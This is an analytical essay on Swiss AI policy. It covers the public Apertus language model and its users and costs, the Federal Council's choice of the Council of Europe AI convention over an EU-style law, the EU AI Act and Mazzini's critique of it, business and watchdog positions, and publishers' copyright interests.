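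Christian Winkler, a professor in Nuremberg, then tried the larger model himself. It got the founding date of the Heise publishing house wrong and mixed correct and incorrect facts about its magazines. It counted two e's in "strawberry", which has one. It answered a programming question in excellent French, with code that worked. In Ladin, a language of the Dolomites, it kept repeating the same sentences about algae. When Winkler asked for its name in Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages, it replied in English that the question might contain a typo, but it translated a text into Romansh well. A handful of questions is hardly a rigorous test, but Winkler's conclusion that Apertus cannot keep up with the best models agrees with the developers' own technical report.

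### Apertus after a year

Some users were much ruder than Winkler, calling the model "unusable" within weeks of its launch, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype*. The article also reports more than four million downloads in the first year. Downloads are a weak measure of success because they are free and may not lead to any use. Oleg Lavrovsky, who looks after the Apertus community, knows of at least 70 outside organisations or projects that have used the model and more than a hundred models that others have derived from it.

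He can point to serious users. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive administrative documents with Apertus, and AI Singapore built a version of its model for South-East Asian languages on Apertus. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another user, Bajour, a small online news outlet in Basel that runs the model on its own machines to prepare political news for a daily newsletter. Its journalists also use the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

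Version 1.5, which came out in July 2026, can process images and audio, and it reasons better and follows instructions more reliably than the first release. The team has also made 16 compact models for weaker hardware and plans version 2.0 for 2027. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested the new version in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. The new version gave more useful answers than its predecessor and declined more readily when it lacked information. It still trailed commercial models on Liip's most important criterion, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip also found that some mistakes had causes besides the model. For example, an answer about Zurich's population was wrong partly because the search software had picked an outdated source. Liip had not used Apertus for any client.

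Artificialy, a company in Ticino, is happier with Apertus. It often prefers the model for translation, especially between Switzerland's national languages, but finds it weaker than other open-weight models at tasks that require a series of independent actions, such as comparing and booking flights. Federico Magnolfi, a specialist at the company, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its release.

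Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's leaders, replies that Apertus is not meant to compete with the most advanced private models. That is a fair answer to anyone who expected a Swiss ChatGPT, but a weaker one to the comparison with other free models. The original 70-billion-parameter version scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning on the developers' own benchmarks. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore thinks openness is part of the reason, since a developer who has to show all the data has to leave some of it out.

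### Public money for a public model

Taxpayers have paid for most of this. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal institutes of technology, funds the work, and Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company, contributes as a partner. The press release gives no sum in francs, but it says the project, including research on specialised models, received more than 10 million hours of computing on the graphics processors of Alps, the national supercomputer. At a guessed rental price of two dollars an hour, that would come to more than 20 million dollars. Other scientists would like to use Alps too, and Lavrovsky concedes there is debate about who gets how much.

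The NZZ's test for state action, whether it is indispensable, is useful here. Ticino's example is less persuasive than it looks, because a canton can keep its documents on its own servers with any open-weight model, including one from Alibaba. A stronger argument is that Apertus handles the Swiss languages well, though the praise for its translations comes from a firm that sells services based on it. AI Singapore had the best reason for choosing it, which was to know exactly what data the model had learned from. Very few models of this size allow that.

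Joshua Tan, who runs an international service that offers access to Apertus, compares public AI to motorways, water pipes and power grids. The comparison is too generous to the project, because people rarely get to choose between several free motorways to the same place, but they can choose between several free language models, some of them better than Apertus. The market supplies hardly any models whose training anyone can inspect. People can therefore support the spending on liberal grounds if they consider such openness indispensable, but not if they only want a good free chatbot.

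### The jargon of inevitability

On 21 January 2026, NZZ published *The Jargon of Inevitability*, a guest article in which the Swiss physicist and philosopher Eduard Kaeser attacks the way the AI industry talks and discusses what the labs' confidence does to public debate. Kaeser writes that hardly anything encourages intellectual laziness as much as the claim that a development cannot be stopped. He hears this claim in business forecasts, political speeches and everyday conversation. He thinks its most notorious form is "There is no alternative", the slogan that people associate with Margaret Thatcher and that he calls a "neoliberal primal scream".

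Kaeser argues that AI's "prophets" talk this way to clear a path to the goals they prefer. Anyone who brings up the environment or regulation then seems to be standing in the way of progress. He singles out the American investor Marc Andreessen.

Kaeser's argument is logical. If nothing could stop AI, nobody would need to argue against regulating it, and a company that campaigns against a law evidently believes the law would make a difference. His opponents can answer that "inevitable" is often shorthand for a real difficulty. Each company and each country may fear that others will go ahead if it holds back, so they all go ahead, including those that would rather wait. That was also the weak point in Leonhard's plan for a ceiling on chips. But such a race is a problem of agreement and enforcement. Governments have sometimes solved such problems, and people who call the outcome inevitable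 have usually not tried to.

The NZZ's guidelines reflect the same suspicion of the language of inevitability as Kaeser's, although his phrase "a primal scream of neoliberalism" may sound out of place in a newspaper that professes classical liberalism. The paper's reporters are not always so wary. Schneider, for example, used the language of inevitability about universities that allow students to use AI. He had a better case than most, because a ban would be a poor alternative if no one could enforce it.

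The sums at stake have grown since Kaeser wrote. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised 107.3 billion dollars, according to Inside IT's *Trotz KI-Skepsis* (2026), surpassing the record of 75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. Buyers of such shares pay mostly for future growth, which gives any AI company a motive to describe that growth as certain, even if its prospectus must also list the risks.

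## Reporting and comment on Swiss and EU regulation

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decided against an AI law on the EU model. It chose instead to ratify the AI Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to amend existing Swiss laws where the treaty requires it. The decision is a good test for a liberal newspaper because Switzerland can keep its own rules light but cannot vote on the rules of the EU, its biggest export market.

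### What the government chose

The Federal Council had ordered a study of its options in November 2023. It could keep regulating AI sector by sector without ratifying the treaty, ratify the treaty and change Swiss law accordingly, or do that and also move Swiss law towards the AI Act. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* explains that the third option would have given Swiss companies the same conditions as their EU competitors, which might have made it easier to sell in the EU but would have meant dense regulation at home.

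The Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM, or OFCOM in English) produced the overview report behind the decision, *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). In the accompanying legal analysis, the Federal Office of Justice concluded that Swiss law already applies to AI in full. Ratifying the treaty would require some adjustments, while moving closer to the AI Act would take far-reaching legislation.

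The government took the middle course. It plans to make amendments as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The Swiss Federal Council's press release of that day, *AI regulation* (2025), gives healthcare and transport as examples of sectors where work continues. The law firm Homburger writes in *Swiss AI Regulation* that there will be no Swiss equivalent of the AI Act.

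The Council of Europe is easily confused with the EU but is not part of it, and Switzerland belongs only to the Council. The AI Convention commits states to protecting people's rights when AI is used, whereas the AI Act puts duties directly on companies. The convention leaves states a lot of freedom in how they protect those rights, especially with private companies.

### A draft law that is not yet public

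Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for OFCOM, signed the convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025. A signature only announces the intention to ratify, and ratification needs parliament's approval. The government had planned to open a consultation on a draft law by the end of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a status report that OFCOM published on 28 October, gives the date as spring 2027.

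As of December 2026, no draft of the bill is public, only a list of subjects: transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. After cantons, parties and associations comment in the consultation, the bill still has to go through parliament. A referendum could add a couple of years, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland in no rush to tame artificial intelligence*. The law will probably not be in force much before 2030.

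The voluntary part is further along. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) describes two new documents. One surveys what federal agencies are doing about AI in their own sectors. The other is a "toolbox" for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code, with ready-made passages at three levels of detail. Adopting these passages takes an association little effort, but such a code binds only those who sign it.

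Parliament has meanwhile become more interested. *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026) reported in July that Geneva will host the international AI summit in June 2027 and that Rösti wants international rules to be as lean as possible. Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that National Council members from all parliamentary groups want the summit to focus on global AI risks. Thirty members of the two chambers then founded a parliamentary group on AI, led by Dominik Blunschy (Inside IT, *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich*, 2026).

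Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that in November the Federal Council rejected a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it shared part of the aim. The idea of global limits, which Gerd Leonhard put forward in a sponsored interview on the NZZ website, therefore has some backing in Bern. However, support from every group does not amount to a majority, and a motion on severe risks need not include a ceiling on chips.

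### The AI Act and its reach into Switzerland

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Mazzini's slides, *EU AI Act* (2025), show four tiers. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour. High-risk systems, such as recruitment software and medical devices, are legal if they meet certain requirements and pass an assessment before they go on sale. For chatbots and deepfakes, people must be told that they are dealing with AI. Everything else is unrestricted. The tiers can overlap, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants could fall under both the high-risk and the disclosure rules. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which have no single use.

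The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there, or if people in the EU use the output. A Swiss manufacturer that sells an AI-assisted scanner to German hospitals has to comply whatever the Federal Council decides. Fines for banned practices can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This explains why the Swiss business magazine Bilanz ran a guide to the Act under the headline *Millionenbusse möglich* ("Fine in the millions possible", 2026).

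### Light rules at home, market access abroad

The NZZ's article on the February 2025 decision dealt with this problem. According to a news aggregator's summary, it considered the EU's regulation excessive but warned that many Swiss products must meet EU rules to keep their market access. One article known from a summary is weak evidence of the paper's line, but both points fit its declared outlook, even though they support different approaches to regulation.

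Liberals who distrust the state will like the Federal Council's decision, but those who care about free trade also have to consider exporters, who will have to follow the AI Act anyway. Lighter Swiss rules mainly help companies that sell only in Switzerland. Exporters could even find a second, different set of rules a nuisance, and might prefer a Swiss copy of the AI Act if the EU then accepted Swiss tests and certificates.

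That "if" is important because matching EU law does not guarantee access to the EU market. Switzerland and the EU have an agreement to recognise each other's product tests, and Switzerland had brought its law on medical devices into line with the EU's. In May 2021 the EU nevertheless declined to update the agreement for those devices because of a dispute over the two sides' general relationship. Swiss manufacturers have since needed a representative inside the EU to sell there. The case is a good argument for the Federal Council's choice, since it suggests that Switzerland could take on the whole burden of the AI Act and still not get the benefit. It also supports the NZZ's warning, because it shows how quickly access can become more expensive.

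### The drafter who turned against his law

On 12 September 2025 the NZZ published an interview with Gabriele Mazzini, who had led the drafting of the AI Act at the European Commission but had since left and was working as a researcher and adviser. He said in the interview that the Act was not a model to follow. Three weeks earlier he had shown the slides with the four tiers to digitalswitzerland, a Swiss business initiative, under the title "EU AI Act – a model to follow?"

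Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a blog post on European economic policy, gives a detailed account of what Mazzini told the NZZ. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. When ChatGPT came out, the member states' governments were a week away from agreeing on their version. What Mazzini calls "apocalyptic scenarios" followed, including an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Lawmakers wanted a result before their terms ended in 2024, so they added a section on general-purpose models to the nearly finished law instead of starting a separate process. Mazzini would now stop the Act and undo what already applies, or change it substantially. He doubts that the technology should have a law of its own and told the NZZ, "It would have been better to close specific legal gaps."

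The Federal Council had decided on roughly the same approach, closing specific gaps, seven months earlier. Mazzini's criticism therefore helps defenders of the Swiss approach. It is credible because few people know the Act better and because disowning his best-known work must have been unpleasant.

His explanation covers only part of the trouble, however. As the Silicon Continent post points out, the high-risk categories are older than the rush over ChatGPT, and so is the cumbersome system of authorities in 27 countries. Those parts go back to the proposal that Mazzini helped to write. Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, agrees that the problem is wider than the late additions. He found nothing new in the content of the NZZ interview and thought it remarkable only because of who was speaking. (He dates the ChatGPT shock to early 2024. The chatbot came out in November 2022, which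 fits Mazzini's timeline much better.)

Some of the Act's critics exaggerate. The Silicon Continent post cites an American entrepreneur who would not bring his teaching software to Europe because he thought it would soon be illegal there. The software adapts lessons to each child, which puts it in the high-risk tier. It would still be legal, but it would need documentation, human oversight and an assessment, which are expensive. The Act does forbid one possible feature, inferring pupils' emotions to adapt to their frustration.

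The NZZ's interview with Mazzini circulated well beyond Switzerland, and critics of the Act cited it as an insider's testimony. Publishing the interview did not mean that the NZZ endorsed his opinion.

### Delay instead of reform

The EU chose to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules, then due in August 2026. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had called for their suspension four days after the interview, and later that autumn the Commission announced that it would revise the Act. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, reports that some commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the move. The civil society groups that had fought for the law protested.

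The European Parliament adopted the changes, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls them more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels mainly gained time. In the taz article *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*, Bergt (2026) explained that further parts of the Act took effect in early August, but important ones did not.

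Erixon had already objected that a pause would delay the law without improving it. He could see two reasons for one: many companies do not yet understand what the Act requires of them, and Europe has to catch up in using AI. But he thought a year or two would be too short to help with either, and that other EU laws on data would remain an obstacle.

Switzerland can learn from how hard the EU finds it to withdraw rules. Netzwoche's *Überbordende Digitalregulierung* (2026) describes the wider effort to reduce EU digital law as a failure so far because of political resistance, and recommends that Switzerland show more restraint. The NZZ's own guidelines favour improvements that can be revised later, and by that standard the AI Act is a poor model even for people who share its aims. But a country that waits for perfect knowledge also leaves people unprotected in the meantime, and how much that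 matters depends on how AI is already affecting them.

### The business federation and the watchdog

economiesuisse, the largest Swiss business federation, thinks existing law protects people well enough. It welcomed the Federal Council's decision within hours. In economiesuisse's *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025), Angela Anthamatten and Lukas Federer argue that many Swiss laws are already "KI-ready" and that the state should regulate the process and not the tool. They reject a law on the EU model. They also want Swiss rules to be compatible with the EU's, so that no new trade barriers arise. This is very close to the position in the summary of the NZZ article, in both its halves.

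The federation has since taken a firmer tone. Economiesuisse's *KI in der Schweiz* (2026), a position paper from March, rejects any law specifically about AI and would allow only isolated changes to existing laws. If the draft contains new duties to assess the risks of AI, the federation could in spring 2027 oppose the result of a government approach it had praised.

In one of its arguments, economiesuisse warns that if Switzerland does not allow people to use AI's potential, other countries will. Eduard Kaeser, who attacked the jargon of inevitability in the NZZ, would object to this argument. The warning is true, but it would be just as true of a harmful use of AI, so it cannot show which rules are excessive.

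AlgorithmWatch CH, the Swiss branch of an organisation that examines automated decisions, starts from systems already in use. Its head, Angela Müller, opens *Der Artificial Intelligence Act der EU* (Müller, 2022), an early article on the draft AI Act, by listing credit checks, the sorting of job applications, estimates of an unemployed person's chances of finding work and forecasts of whether a prisoner will reoffend, none of which requires superintelligence. In *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, an interview with Heimann, she insists that AI is not an unstoppable force of nature and attributes Switzerland's slowness to intensive lobbying. Business got much of what it wanted in February 2025, which is consistent with her explanation but does not prove it, because a government of mostly centre-right ministers might have made the same choice without lobbying.

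The disagreement between the two organisations is clearest in the case of job applications. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, the maker of recruitment software must check it for bias before selling it. Under the Swiss approach, a rejected applicant relies mostly on laws that offer a remedy afterwards, such as those on data protection and on equal treatment of women and men. Switzerland has no general law against discrimination by private employers. Liberals often prefer to let people act freely and hold them liable for the harm they cause, but this works only if victims can discover the harm. An applicant rejected by a program usually never learns why, or even that one was used. Without the transparency rules in the coming draft, liability is therefore hardly a substitute for checks in advance.

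The NZZ texts present the EU as having gone too far, which is also economiesuisse's view. In his essay, Kaeser agrees with Müller that nobody has to accept AI as fate. Müller concludes that Switzerland needs binding rules soon, which goes further than the paper's February article and is nearly the opposite of Mazzini's position.

### The publisher's interest in copyright

Newspaper publishers have a direct interest in copyright. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text, and journalism is valuable for this because it is edited and constantly new. A chatbot that answers questions about the news can also keep readers away from the newspaper that paid for the reporting. This is why the heads of the NZZ's parent company complained to shareholders.

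In December 2024 Petra Gössi, a member of the Council of States and former president of the FDP, submitted a motion to better protect intellectual property against misuse by AI. She was mainly concerned with journalism, and the motion would require AI companies to get the rights holders' consent before using it. The Council of States approved the motion in March 2025, a month after the Federal Council had decided to regulate as little as possible.

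A politician from the party of limited government can defend this new restriction, which publishers support, on liberal grounds. Classical liberals have always considered protecting property rights an indispensable part of the state's work, and a publisher can argue that it wants only what a landowner has. There is also a liberal argument against the restriction, because copyright is a monopoly granted by the state, and copyright law has always left people free to learn from a text without paying again. The central question is whether training a model is more like reading or more like copying. A strict consent rule would affect Swiss developers too. The Apertus team respects website owners' refusals but does not ask every owner for permission first.

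The media also have a say in the voluntary part of Swiss AI policy. The Swiss Federal Administration reports that an advisory board under Rösti discussed the media and energy industries' ideas for self-regulation. Publishers can want voluntary codes for their own use of AI and binding law for companies that use their articles without contradicting themselves, but both positions suit them. When the NZZ writes about Gössi's motion, it should therefore disclose in the article that its publisher stands to gain.

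The Mazzini interview is curious given the same interest, because the NZZ's newsroom gave a page to a man who would rather have stopped a law that is useful to the paper. The section he criticised most, a late addition on general-purpose models, requires their developers to respect publishers' refusals under EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data. Both duties help the NZZ in Germany, where its business is growing.
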